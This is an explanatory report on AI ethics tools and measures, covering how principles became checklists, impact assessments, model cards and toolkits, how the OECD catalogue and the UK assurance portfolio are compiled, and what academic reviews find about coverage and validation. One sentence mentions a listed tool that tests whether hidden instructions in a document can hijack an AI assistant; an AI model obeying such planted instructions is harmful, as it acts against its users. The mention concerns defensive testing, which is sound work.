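# Why AI ethics tools and measures are fragmented, and how far they are used

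## What AI ethics tools are and how they grew out of principles

An AI ethics tool is anything made to help people apply ethical principles to a particular AI system, including checklists, assessment forms, document templates, software and training courses. A principle is a general ethical aim such as fairness, transparency or privacy. Governments, companies and researchers began publishing large numbers of AI principles after 2016, and much of the work on tools since then has been an attempt to give engineers something more usable.

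To apply a principle to a working system, someone has to turn it into a requirement, a condition specific enough to check. The team can then use a tool to check whether the system meets it. Some tools also contain measures, which are defined procedures for giving a number or rating to one ethical quality of an AI system, such as how much a model's error rates differ between men and women.

One European Union expert group published both a set of principles and a tool based on them. The European Commission appointed the group of 52 experts in 2018, and its guidelines of April 2019 start from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability (roughly, that people can find out how a system reaches its results). From these the group derived seven requirements, including "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness", and under each it wrote questions for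 organisations to answer about their own systems. More than 350 stakeholders took part in a pilot, and in July 2020 the group presented the revised questions as the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*. According to the European Commission's website for the list, the revision made it shorter and removed ambiguous adjectives.

The answers are an organisation's own account of its work. Someone still has to compute a measure to find out how a model treats two groups of people. Digital Catapult, a British organisation that works with AI start-ups, included this step in a framework described in *Ethics as a service* (Morley, Elhalal and colleagues, 2021). The framework starts with five principles, followed by seven interpretations of them, a set of questions, and finally practical tools such as software libraries for detecting bias in data.

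### How the principles multiplied

In *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) of ETH Zurich made the standard count of the early documents. They found 84 containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88% of which had come out after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. The United States accounted for 20 and the United Kingdom for 14, while no African or South American country had issued one of its own. The researchers sorted the wording of the documents under 11 principles.

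| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Some of the terms counted under it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, interpretability, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | equality, non-discrimination, diversity, redress |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | safety, security, prevention of harm |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability |
| Privacy | 47 | personal or private information |
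| Beneficence | 41 | well-being, common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | consent, choice, empowerment |
| Trust | 28 | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | social security, cohesion |

No principle appeared in all 84 documents, but the top five each appeared in more than half, which Jobin and colleagues read as an emerging convergence. They also found that the documents largely agreed on the names of the principles but diverged on what each one meant, why it mattered, whom it concerned and how to carry it out. Several principles had no practical requirement attached. Among documents that called for more transparency, some wanted organisations to disclose their source code, and others their use of data or the limits of their systems. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations mostly proposed audits, while companies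 tended to propose technical solutions. Some proposals were hard to reconcile with others. For example, larger and more diverse datasets might reduce bias, but they conflict with giving individuals more control over their data.

Later collections were larger. Morley and colleagues cite an AlgorithmWatch inventory that held more than 160 documents in 2020, and *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022) reviewed 200. Different people compiled these collections using different rules, so comparing their sizes does not give a reliable growth rate, though the upward trend is clear enough.

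### From "what" to "how"

Early reviewers noticed that the new principles closely resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics, which have shaped medical practice for decades. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that this resemblance was little reassurance, because AI development lacks several features of medicine. Doctors share a basic aim, the patient's health, and have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. Private developers owe that kind of duty to shareholders. Medicine also has a long professional history in which failures led to revised standards, as when the Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi human experiments. It has ethics committees, licensing boards and other established ways of turning principles into everyday rules, whereas methods for building values into software had mostly stayed in universities. A negligent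 doctor can lose the licence to practise, while an engineer expelled from a professional society can keep working.

Mittelstadt calls fairness and dignity "essentially contested concepts", on which people can sincerely and rationally hold conflicting views. These conflicts stay hidden while people discuss only the principle, and emerge when someone has to build something. Mittelstadt argues that translating a principle into requirements takes a new ethical decision at each step, and that each decision needs its own justification because agreement on the principle is not enough. Two teams can therefore accept the same principle and make tools that contradict each other without either team having made a mistake.

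Mittelstadt also doubted that written commitments change conduct. He cited a meta-analysis of professional codes, which found that a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless the organisation had made it part of its culture and enforced it. Because this evidence concerns codes outside AI, it is only an indirect reason to doubt AI ethics checklists.

In the same year Jessica Morley and colleagues described the next phase of AI ethics as a move from the "what" to the "how". They gathered the methods and tools available to developers, sorted them by principle and by stage of development, and found most of them hard to use. In their 2021 paper they added that almost all such tools were either too flexible, so that a company could choose whichever reading of a principle suited it, or too strict, imposing one reading where society had not settled on any. They still defended the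 principles, writing that nobody complains that a country's constitution doesn't directly help regulate medical appliances, since detailed law does that. The comparison is fair, but a constitution comes with a legislature and courts, and Mittelstadt found that AI development lacked institutions of roughly that kind.

Some AI ethics tools were derived from principles, as in the European case, while others came out of technical research and were linked to a principle afterwards. Hladikova, Wang and Martinho (2025), in *The Third Moment of AI Ethics*, describe a single sequence in which principles came first, then general tools, and now the field needs tools that fit particular industries. They judged that neither the principles nor the tools had yet become part of ordinary technical work. Their sequence does not fully fit two widely cited tools, the model card and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Both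 date from 2018, before Mittelstadt or Morley wrote, and their makers did not start from a list of principles. The model card's inventors cited the datasheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components, and evidence that commercial face recognition made more errors on darker-skinned women. IBM's researchers packaged techniques from eight published papers on fairness in machine learning.

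### The kinds of tool

A checklist is a list of questions or steps that a team goes through during its work. One example is the *AI Fairness Checklist* by Madaio and colleagues, which Microsoft hosts. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, researchers developed it with 48 practitioners from a dozen companies. Its preamble states that no single definition of fairness suits every application and that nobody can guarantee a fair system. Teams should instead write down their priorities and trade-offs.

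An impact assessment is a structured written inquiry into whom an AI system may affect, how, and what the organisation will do about it. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a mandatory questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four levels, from little impact to very high impact. The level determines which safeguards the department must adopt, and the department must publish the result.

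A model card is a short standard document that states a model's intended use, performance and limits. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that a card of one or two pages accompany each released model, with results broken down by group, such as age or skin type, and by combinations of groups. They conceded that a card's usefulness depends on the integrity of whoever writes it.

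A toolkit is software that computes measures or changes a model or its data. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) presents IBM's free toolkit, which has more than 70 measures of bias and nine methods for reducing it. Training material is a looser category. The Alan Turing Institute (2023), Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published a fairness workbook that combines group activities with a bias self-assessment and a "fairness position statement", so it is also partly a checklist and partly a document template.

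### Fairness in a loan model

Suppose a public bank working under rules like Canada's wants a model to predict which applicants will repay a loan. The principle is fairness, and the bank can take a requirement from the European Banking Authority's guidelines. *Evaluating AI fairness in credit scoring with the BRIO tool* (2024) reports that these guidelines require such models to protect groups against direct and indirect discrimination.

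A checklist turns this into a question, such as whether the team has looked for unfair bias in the data and the model. The team can honestly answer yes before anyone has decided what "unfair" means. It might mean that the bank approves women less often than men overall, or that it approves women less often than men among people who would repay. A model can be unfair in only one of these senses.

In the impact assessment, staff record whether the model uses protected characteristics, how a refusal would affect an applicant's economic interests, how easily the bank could reverse the refusal and how the applicant could appeal. The assessment gives them an impact level and the safeguards for that level. The bank's managers must still decide whether it should automate its lending at all.

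The model card has a field for the groups on which the developer tested the model. Mitchell and colleagues separate the groups that matter from the groups tested, because the data may not record everything of interest, and they want the developer to explain any difference. But the developer chooses which groups to report, so a card with separate results for women and for older people can fail to show that a model does badly only for older women.

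Last, someone runs a toolkit to compute a measure. Bellamy and colleagues say that no measure is best in all contexts and that the choice depends on subject knowledge and "worldview". The choice matters in lending because some definitions of fairness ignore whether applicants are creditworthy, as *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) points out. The toolkit then calculates the chosen measure, but the team still doesn't know whether the result is good enough. *5. Fairness*, part of the Australian Government's guidance to its own impact assessment, tells teams to set their own acceptance criteria and to plan what they will do if the system misses them.

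A team could complete all four records accurately without noticing that they are inconsistent. The checklist answer might be based on equal approval rates, and the computed measure on equal treatment of people who would repay. The card might also leave out a group that the impact assessment lists as vulnerable.

### What "fragmented" can mean

People who call the field fragmented may have different complaints. One is isolation, meaning that people make tools without reference to existing ones. Evidence for this would come from makers' citations, interviews with makers, and whether their forms and software work together. AI Fairness 360 is an awkward case because its makers knew the field well. They reviewed seven earlier open-source fairness packages and set out to unify such efforts, but they still added an eighth package.

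A separate complaint is that coverage is uneven, with many tools for some principles or lifecycle stages (the phases from deciding to build a system to monitoring it in use) and few for others. Academic reviews and public collections, such as the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, provide relevant counts, but these depend on the categories chosen beforehand. A category may also be empty because its principle is hard to turn into software. For example, it is not obvious what software for dignity would compute.

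Different taxonomies (sets of categories for sorting tools, measures, risks or harms) also place the same items in incompatible categories. For example, Jobin and colleagues counted redress, the means by which a refused borrower can contest the decision, under justice and fairness. The European experts put it under accountability, and Digital Catapult treats accountability as part of explicability. Someone searching by category for a tool to handle appeals would have to look in a different place in each taxonomy. Only an item-by-item comparison of taxonomies can establish how common such differences are.

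A field can have one of these problems without the others. For example, a single company could build a well-coordinated set of tools that all concern privacy. Coverage would be very uneven, but the tools would not be isolated from one another.

The principle-practice gap, the difference between the principles an organisation endorses and what its teams do, is similarly ambiguous. In some cases no suitable tool exists. Catalogues and reviews are the natural evidence of this, but they are better at showing that a tool exists than that it doesn't, because companies keep some tools private.

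In other cases the tool exists but teams don't use it. Evidence on this comes from interviews, surveys and public records, such as the assessments that Canadian departments must publish. The evidence needs to show uptake, meaning actual use in work on real systems, because people who have heard of a tool or approve of it have not necessarily used it. Surveys can also get too few responses to show much about an industry. Hladikova and colleagues, for example, wrote to 40 autonomous-driving companies about their own tool and received nine responses.

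The hardest case to detect is a tool that teams use but that has no effect. A published assessment proves that somebody filled in the form, but a loan model may still treat applicants exactly as it would have without the assessment. To find out whether a tool changes anything, researchers need a comparison, such as between similar teams working with and without it, or between the same system before and after its use. Evidence that a tool is usable, or that it has the effect its makers claim, is called validation. Morley and colleagues found little evidence of such effects in 2021.

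## How the public catalogues are compiled

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs the Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI, a public website for finding AI ethics tools. Researchers also use it as a dataset, because it sorts hundreds of tools by type, ethical objective and other categories. The British government keeps a smaller collection, the Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques, which contains accounts of tools in use. The number of tools of any kind in either collection depends on how entries are added. For example, a catalogue may list few privacy tools because few exist or because few were submitted.

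### How an entry reaches the OECD catalogue

Anyone can submit a tool to the OECD's catalogue, whether or not they made it. The OECD asks submitters for a description of at most 80 words, at least one link to the tool's website or code, and their relation to the tool. Submitters also fill in categories such as type, objectives, origin, scope, "adoptability" and incentives for implementation. These categories come largely from *Tools for trustworthy AI*, a 2021 OECD framework for comparing tools. OECD Secretariat staff review each entry before publishing it.

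The OECD recognises three types of tool. Technical tools address properties such as bias, robustness and security, and are mostly software. Procedural tools guide an organisation's work through means such as risk management methods or codes of conduct. Educational tools include training programmes and teaching materials. The types overlap because the definitions of technical and procedural tools both include standards, certification and lifecycle tools. An entry can also have more than one type, so a count by type depends partly on how submitters classify their own tools.

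Some tools enter the OECD's catalogue without being submitted. The OECD's software searches GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and adds popular AI projects to the catalogue as technical tools. It measures popularity by stars, which users click to bookmark a project, and forks, which are copies users make to change or build on the code. ChatGPT then labels each project with the principles it serves, its purpose, its lifecycle stage and its intended users. The OECD says these labels are then reviewed.

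The OECD gives two thresholds for selecting popular projects on the same page, the 99th percentile for stars and forks in one passage and the 90th percentile for each AI principle in another. The choice of threshold affects both the size of the catalogue and the apparent balance between principles. If GitHub held 1,000 projects on fairness and 100 on environmental sustainability, the 90th-percentile rule would admit the top tenth of each group, or about 100 and 10. A single cut-off at the 99th percentile would admit about 11 projects in all, and all of them could be about fairness if fairness projects attract more stars.

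It is also unclear how much of the catalogue comes from each route. In its disclosures, the OECD says the catalogue is "largely populated" with submissions from outside practitioners, but on its main information page it says most of the technical tools are popular GitHub projects. Both statements can be true only if technical tools make up a small enough share of the catalogue, or if the OECD counts automatically collected projects as submissions.

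The OECD also names Papers with Code as a source for numerical measures, which it calls metrics. This free website linked machine learning papers to their code and results until Meta closed it in July 2025. CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code · Shutdown record*, written by a competing service, reports that nobody maintains the old interface through which other programs could query the site. Both that record and Coursera's *Papers with Code* report that the old data are still public. In May 2026 a member of the open-source team at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, started a revival at a new address. A week after the launch, Niels (2026), in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*, reported about 3,000 evaluation results. The revived site is a new database, and the OECD's page mentions neither it nor the closure. Unless the OECD has changed its method without saying so, new metrics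 probably stopped arriving by this route in mid-2025.

Partner institutions also supply entries. The AI Standards Hub, a British project led by the Alan Turing Institute, contributes technical standards from its own database, according to Khullar's *AI Standards Hub makes its AI standards available on the OECD Catalogue*.

Twice a year the OECD, with the help of groups representing business, trade unions and civil society, encourages organisations to add tools and update existing entries. Its stated rule is to remove any entry that goes two years without an update. This should clear out some abandoned tools, but it also means that the change in the total from one year to the next doesn't show how many tools people made in between. Upload dates don't show this either. For example, researchers presented TrustLLM, a toolkit for testing language models, in 2024, but its upload date is October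 2026.

### What the OECD checks

The OECD promises contributors that it will vet each submission before publishing it, and says on its information page that the Secretariat does this "to ensure accuracy and objectivity". But in the disclaimer at the foot of that page, it describes the tools as "not vetted or endorsed by the OECD or its member countries". In separate disclosures, the OECD says that it and its partners "do not independently verify" the accuracy or completeness of outside information, and warns that entries may contain errors.

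Staff may vet the description but never test the tool, which would partly reconcile these statements. The OECD entries from October and November 2026 suggest that someone is editing them. They share a neutral style and include cautions that a marketing department would probably leave out, such as that a Korean record-keeping product is at an early stage and does not certify compliance. But some conflict remains, because the disclosures cover the information in the entries as well as the tools. The safest assumption is that an entry is a contributor's description that staff have checked for relevance and tone.

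Companies sometimes present a catalogue listing as approval. Holistic AI, a vendor of AI governance software, announced that the OECD had "accepted" several of its products. It called them "the approved tools", and they included its bias audits for a New York City law. A customer could easily take this to mean that an international organisation had examined the audits and found them sound.

### How wide the definition of a tool is

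The OECD counts as a tool any "instrument, method or resource" that can help someone implement its AI principles. Under this broad definition, its listings from the summer of 2026 include FlowMS, an AI system that analyses water-meter data to detect anomalies and save water in Amazon's buildings. The description of FlowMS doesn't mention making an AI system fairer, safer or easier to understand. It may have qualified because the OECD's principles also cover AI's benefits to society. Another entry, Amazon Nova Premier, is itself an AI model, which Amazon evaluated for dangerous capabilities. GovAI, a platform that gives Australian public servants access to AI, has two entries with the same upload date, one as an educational tool and the other as a technical one.

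Principles can also count as tools. In October 2026 the catalogue added nine principles for using AI in cybersecurity from CREST, an industry body, and a separate entry for a charter whose signatories publicly support them. A company could adopt both and still need a tool to put the principles into practice.

Other recent entries are closer to what most people would expect. A checklist for companies in Qatar has 13 points on AI and personal data, each with the legal article it is based on. A bias auditing program for beginners reads a table of decisions, calculates the approval rate for each group and uses Fairlearn, an existing open-source library, to report the gap between them. The program may well be useful to someone who has never run such a test, but it is one more fairness tool that offers no new way to measure fairness.

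The metrics section is similarly loose. The OECD lists SHAP and LIME, two methods for explaining a model's outputs. SHAP calculates how much each input, such as an applicant's income, contributed to a prediction, but it does not rate how explainable the model is. The OECD also lists the Hellinger distance, which compares any two probability distributions and has no ethical content until someone decides which distributions to compare. On its form for submitting metrics, the OECD defines a metric in terms that fit an account of using a tool better than they fit a measure.

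### What 938 entries contain

The catalogue is public and already sorted, which makes it convenient for statistics. In *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools*, Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026) counted all 938 tools in the catalogue on 17 July 2025. Transparency was the most common objective, followed by fairness and robustness. Few tools dealt with explainability, digital security or environmental sustainability. Educational tools were the rarest of the three types.

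| Type of tool | Most common objectives | Objectives with few tools |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | transparency, robustness, fairness | explainability, security |
| Procedural | transparency, fairness, privacy | explainability, data governance, security, environmental sustainability |
| Educational | transparency, privacy, fairness, human agency and control | explainability, data governance, security, environmental sustainability |

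Papademas and colleagues conclude that people have made tools for what is easiest or most in demand, such as bias audits and documentation. They acknowledge that they used the OECD's labels without recoding any entries, and that their results apply only to entries that met the OECD's inclusion rules.

Those labels matter most for the finding on explainability. A program that shows which inputs led a bank's model to refuse a loan could reasonably be labelled as either transparency or explainability, and ChatGPT chose the initial label for projects from GitHub. When Jobin and colleagues compared sets of principles, they counted explainability as part of transparency. Under their scheme, the gap would disappear even if no new tools were written. Papademas and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between the two is ambiguous but still recommend more work on explainability.

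The shortage of tools for environmental sustainability is more convincing, because the category is easier to tell apart from the others and few sets of principles mention it either. But counting an entry like FlowMS under that label could inflate the total, since it uses AI to help the environment and does not reduce AI's own environmental impact.

The finding that security tools are scarce may already be out of date. Of the 20 newest listings in mid-November 2026, nine concern security, judging by their descriptions, and seven deal at least partly with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. One tool grades the connectors through which agents reach outside data, and another tests whether hidden instructions in a document can hijack an AI assistant. Twenty listings from a single month are too few to show a trend. They do fit the other finding, on types of tool, since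 13 are labelled technical and seven procedural, and only one of the 20 is labelled educational, as well as technical.

Of the 938 tools, 24 were trust marks, which are labels or certificates stating that an AI system or organisation meets certain criteria. One example listed by the OECD is the *AI Trust Standard & Label*, which describes a product's transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability using a tree of criteria, indicators and observable facts. Papademas and colleagues found that the marks mostly covered testing and operation, and less often planning, design and data collection. They were mainly for data scientists, developers and business leaders, and seldom for policymakers.

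In their abstract, Papademas and colleagues extend the finding about stages to "most tools and certifications", but their analysis of stages covers only the 24 marks, under 3% of the catalogue. Marks unsurprisingly concentrate on finished systems, because a certificate usually describes something that already exists. Academic inventories offer better evidence on whether the other 914 tools also neglect early design. The catalogue's own labels may be too incomplete to settle this, since only five of the 20 newest listings show a lifecycle stage.

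### The British collection of cases

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), then a unit of the British government, launched the Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques in June 2023 with techUK, a trade association. Assurance here means measuring and evaluating whether an AI system meets criteria such as laws, standards or an organisation's own values, and communicating the result. The Portfolio collects case studies in which organisations describe how they did this.

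The first cases came from techUK's online questionnaire, *AI Assurance case studies*, which asked for the name of the organisation using the technique. The CDEI would "sift and quality assure" the answers according to their relevance to assurance, trustworthiness and the government's AI principles. These criteria would exclude irrelevant cases, but they did not require evidence that a technique worked. *From principles to practice* (2023), the CDEI blog post announcing the launch, stressed that including a case did not mean endorsing it.

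Visitors can search the cases by sector, business function, kind of AI, principle and technique, and by the same three types that the OECD uses. One of the five principles is "contestability and redress", so the refused borrower's means of appeal, which other taxonomies file under fairness, accountability or explicability, has a category of its own here. Transparency and explainability share one. The search page, *AI assurance techniques*, offers 11 techniques, while the accompanying guidance, DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, describes eight. (DSIT was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.)

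The guidance also has a table matching nine kinds of technique to lifecycle stages. It marks three as usable when a team is first scoping a system, and all nine once the system is in operation. The table lists bias audits only from the development stage onward, although DSIT defines them as covering unfair bias in the input data, which a team gathers two stages earlier. The imbalance that Papademas and colleagues found in trust marks therefore also appears in this official guidance.

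A case study can be more candid than an 80-word description. The limitations section of The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* warns that the approach needs considerable organisational capacity and relies on suppliers who may not want to tell the government everything they know about their systems.

The Portfolio has almost stopped growing. It opened with 14 cases, according to *AI assurance portfolio of techniques published by CDEI*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. Whittaker, writing for the same firm, gave the total as 72 at a later update, when the CDEI had become the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. In November 2026 *Document type*, a technical page on the British government's website, showed 75. The government had by then split up the unit, whose closing blog post in January 2025, *Continuing to drive responsible adoption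 of technology*, reported that its assurance work was moving to a new AI Opportunities Unit within DSIT. The government then abolished DSIT in 2026 and divided its responsibilities between other departments, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*. The Portfolio's search page was still online after an update in April 2026, but the guidance still credits the former unit.

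### What a listing is evidence of

A listing shows that a tool existed when someone submitted it and that somebody wanted others to find it. The submitter is often the tool's maker, who has reason to describe it favourably and little reason to report that customers stopped using it.

Popularity on GitHub depends less on the maker, and it is weak evidence that the code works, since a program nobody could install would struggle to attract forks. But starring a project takes one click, and a student may fork it for a course and never open it again. A bank, meanwhile, can run a toolkit every day without starring or forking it. Star and fork counts therefore miss some real use and include a good deal of mere interest. They also do not show whether a model became fairer after a team used the toolkit.

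The OECD also collects accounts of use, which ought to be better evidence. Its form requires a neutral tone, links each account to a tool and asks whether the contributor tried any alternatives. OECD's *Tool use cases* includes a six-month pilot in which the Dutch province of Fryslân had one of its algorithms assessed, which is clearly uptake. But it also includes a "sample scenario" from human resources that illustrates how a tool for choosing fairness definitions works, and a demonstration on house prices in Boston. Several of its cases also appear in the British Portfolio, so adding the two collections would count some organisations twice.

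The Good Work Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which helps employers involve workers in decisions about algorithms, appears in both collections. The British case study comes from the tool's maker, the Institute for the Future of Work. In late 2024 the OECD's entry had no use cases and included an invitation to get in touch about pilots. Employers may have used the assessment since then without reporting it to either catalogue. Neither the OECD nor the British government asks for reports from organisations that rejected a tool or soon stopped using it, so even a much longer list of cases could not show what share of organisations use these tools.

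## What academic reviews of the tools count and find

Academic reviewers search for tools themselves instead of waiting for people to submit them. In a systematic review, researchers decide in advance which databases and terms to search, which results to keep and how to label them, and they publish these rules so that others can check or repeat the work. The results still depend on the rules, and reviewers of AI ethics tools have chosen very different ones.

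### How 1,313 papers became 226 tools

In *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked at which tools exist for each group of people involved with an AI system at each stage of its life. The four Carnegie Mellon University researchers began with a few search terms, such as "responsible", "governance" and "stakeholder", and found more in the first results, such as "assurance" and "auditing". They combined the terms into phrases, searched each phrase once with "AI" and once with "machine learning", and collected the top 100 papers for each from Google Scholar and Scopus, two search services for academic publications.

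Removing duplicates left 1,313 papers. Five of these were reviews of AI tools and frameworks, and the researchers added the tools in them to their list. They then discarded papers about using AI for other purposes, such as auditing a company's accounts, which left 416. A final screening produced 226 tools.

A tool passed the screening only if it had a concrete method, such as code, a questionnaire or a detailed guide, and gave some indication of who should use it or which stage it concerned. The researchers rejected both general advice and tools they considered too narrow, such as a single method for explaining a model. This is probably why LIME, one of the 27 toolkits examined in *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022), is missing from their table of validated tools. They also excluded tools meant for governments and policymakers, so the results don't show whether such tools exist.

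Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that it remains unclear who in an organisation should use a tool, and when. They had already excluded the tools that were vaguest about this, so the problem is presumably worse in the field as a whole than in their collection.

The researchers then labelled each tool with the roles and stages it addresses. The six roles are leaders, designers, developers, deployers (who check a model beyond its test data and fit it into existing systems), end-users and impacted communities. In the bank example, a loan officer who reads the model's predictions is an end-user, and the applicants are an impacted community. The nine stages run from "value proposition", when an organisation decides whether an AI system is worth having, to monitoring the system in use.

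Two of the researchers separately labelled a small subset of the tools and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They scored .883 for stages and .824 for roles, so they disagreed about 12% and 18% as much as chance would predict. These are good scores, but the researchers do not give the size of the subset or a score for the validation labels, and they labelled the remaining tools individually. Two colleagues who share definitions can also apply them consistently even if other researchers would have drawn the categories differently.

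### Crowded and empty cells

Kuehnert and colleagues classify tools by six roles and nine stages, which gives a matrix of 54 cells. Their percentages cover only the 82 of 226 tools that have some evidence of validation. Of these, 78.0% address developers and 53.7% address designers, but only 18.3% address leaders, 11.0% end-users and 9.8% impacted communities. Statistical modelling is the stage with the most tools, at 59.8%, and value proposition has the fewest, at 17.1%.

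The gaps are larger for particular combinations of group and stage. The appendix lists 45 validated tools for developers at the modelling stage. At the value proposition stage, it lists none for end-users and one for impacted communities. That one is Microsoft's Community Jury, which brings members of a community into decisions about AI. A bank that wanted to ask its loan officers whether a prediction model would be useful to them would therefore find no validated tool for this.

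Several of the existing tools for these two groups work only after the fact. Kuehnert and colleagues mention a method for detecting whether a model's developers trained it on a particular person's writing, and a browser extension that shows people who may be targeting political advertisements at them. These tools can reveal a problem but don't give people a chance to object beforehand.

Few tools cover all nine stages of an AI system's life. The researchers name two validated tools that do: an accountability framework from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, and the AI Fairness Checklist that Microsoft hosts.

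### A low bar for validation

Of the 226 tools in the collection, 82 (36.3%) are validated. The paper gives the remainder as 151, but 226 minus 82 is 144, which matches its percentages. A tool counted as validated if its makers reported some check of its usability or effectiveness. Kuehnert and colleagues accepted pilots and results from real use, but also tests of code and hypothetical case studies.

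A hypothetical case study is weak evidence. The makers of an assessment form might invent a bank, fill in the form on its behalf and publish the result. This would show readers how the form is supposed to work, but not whether real bank staff can understand the questions or whether applicants get fairer decisions afterwards. Model cards were counted among the 82 tools on the basis of two hypothetical case studies. Kuehnert and colleagues acknowledge that such case studies don't establish what a tool can do in the real world, but they don't say how many of the 82 had no stronger evidence. The share of tools whose makers reported evidence from real use must therefore be below 36.3%, possibly far below.

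The 36.3% figure may also miss some evidence, because the researchers looked only at each tool's own documentation and did not count later studies by outsiders. They argue that organisations under time pressure are unlikely to search for such studies. That is plausible, but it means the figure measures only what makers report about their tools.

Judging by one entry, the labelling was fairly generous. The list of validated tools includes Prem's *From ethical AI frameworks to tools* (2023), a review article about tools, and the appendix places it at all nine stages.

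### The earlier reviews

In their 2019 review, Morley and colleagues placed 106 tools and methods in a grid of five principles and seven stages, where a developer could look up, for example, what might help with fairness during testing. The largest group, for explicability during testing, consisted mostly of statistical methods for explaining a model's results after the fact, while very few tools were listed for deployment.

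In *Putting AI ethics to work* (2021), Ayling and Chapman drew on the history of impact assessment and audit to review AI ethics tools. They collected 169 documents, many from companies, governments and charities, and kept the 39 that offered a practical tool. They recorded who would apply each tool, who would use its output, and when. Developers, product managers and quality assurance staff would apply most of the tools, and managers would use the results. Users would apply only two. Nearly all the tools were for self-assessment, and only five involved outside verification or some form of publication. Only five of the 16 AI impact assessments had any process for participation, although environmental impact assessments normally include public consultation.

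Prem sorted the 106 references from the 2019 review again, by type of approach and by ethical issue, without searching for new ones. Two were no longer online. Algorithms and software made up 39% of the approaches, and more than half of all approaches addressed privacy, fairness or explainability. Prem suggests that engineers favour fairness and explainability because they can treat both as properties of the AI system itself, without considering the society around it. He also divided development into nine steps and found no examples for pre-processing data or for monitoring. But he mapped only some of the approaches to steps, because many could serve several, so his findings about steps are less firm than his counts of issues.

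Ortega-Bolaños, Bernal-Salcedo and colleagues (2024) present the largest of these collections in *Applying the ethics of AI*. They searched six databases and Google for material from 2015 to 2022 and found 352 "resources", a word they use for laws, codes of ethics and research articles as well as software. They sorted these by six stages and five principles, with governance as an additional category. Justice applied to 167 resources and autonomy to only 36. They admit that their search terms were too broad, and that their backgrounds in engineering and computer science may have biased their judgement of which principle a resource served.

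| Review | Collection | Main categories | Well served | Poorly served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morley and colleagues | 106 tools and methods | principle, stage | explicability during testing | deployment |
| Ayling and Chapman | 39 tools | who applies the tool, who uses its output, stage of use | developers, early stages | users, marginalised groups |
| Prem | the same 106 references | type of approach, ethical issue | privacy, fairness, explainability | pre-processing, deployment, monitoring |
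| Ortega-Bolaños and colleagues | 352 resources | principle, stage | justice, performance evaluation | autonomy, deployment and monitoring |
| Kuehnert and colleagues | 226 tools | role, stage addressed | developers, data work, modelling | end-users, impacted communities, value proposition |

### Where a model card belongs

A developer writes a model card after training and testing a model, and a customer reads it before or while using the model. A reviewer could reasonably file the card under the stage it describes, the stage when the developer writes it, or the stage when the customer reads it.

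Kuehnert and colleagues classify tools by the stage they address. Their example is the model card, which end-users may read after deployment but which addresses statistical modelling. Their appendix, however, places model cards at six stages, from problem formulation to validation, and under four roles: leaders, developers, end-users and impacted communities. This one document template therefore occupies 24 of the 54 cells in their grid of stages and roles, none of them at deployment or monitoring.

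Prem puts model cards under testing and evaluation, although he notes that they matter mostly to users after deployment. Someone who sorted model cards by when people read them would put them under deployment, or perhaps under procurement, which Ayling and Chapman treat as a stage but Kuehnert and colleagues do not.

How a review classifies a tool makes a real difference where there are few tools. Kuehnert and colleagues list only one validated tool for end-users at deployment, a framework for AI in energy systems. Moving model cards there would raise the count to two, but it would also leave the energy framework as the only entry in four of the cells that model cards now occupy. The apparent gaps would shift even though the supply of tools had not changed.

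A cell can also be filled without containing a tool that people in that role can use at that stage. The appendix seems to list each tool under every combination of its roles and stages, so model cards count as a tool for end-users at the data collection stage. A loan officer can learn from a model card what data the developer used, but by then it is too late to influence how the data was collected.

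AI Fairness 360 is another case, like model cards. Prem reports a clear lack of approaches for pre-processing, although the references he sorted include this toolkit. Kuehnert and colleagues file it under data processing, one of the most crowded stages in their matrix.

### How far the reviews agree

The reviews share much of their material. Prem reused an existing list, and Kuehnert and colleagues added the tools from all four earlier reviews to their own search results, so agreement among the five reviews is weaker evidence than agreement among five separate searches would be. The reviews also disagree more than their summaries suggest, as a comparison of the two largest collections shows. The two collections' stages, shown below, match only roughly, and a tool can be counted at more than one.

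| Part of the lifecycle | Kuehnert and colleagues, 82 validated tools | Ortega-Bolaños and colleagues, 352 resources |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to build | 17.1% | 28.7% |
| Planning and design | 32.9% | 32.1% |
| Data | 50.0% (collection), 53.7% (processing) | 26.4% |
| Building the model | 59.8% | 25.3% |
| Testing and evaluation | 47.6% (testing), 51.2% (validation) | 45.2% |
| Deployment and monitoring | 23.2% (deployment), 26.8% (monitoring) | 20.5% (both together) |

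Both collections contain many tools for testing and few for the stages after it. Prem, and Morley and colleagues, also found little for deployment, so this gap appears under several sets of counting rules. The findings are less consistent for data work and modelling. Kuehnert and colleagues found many tools for these stages, while Ortega-Bolaños and colleagues found fewer resources for them than for planning.

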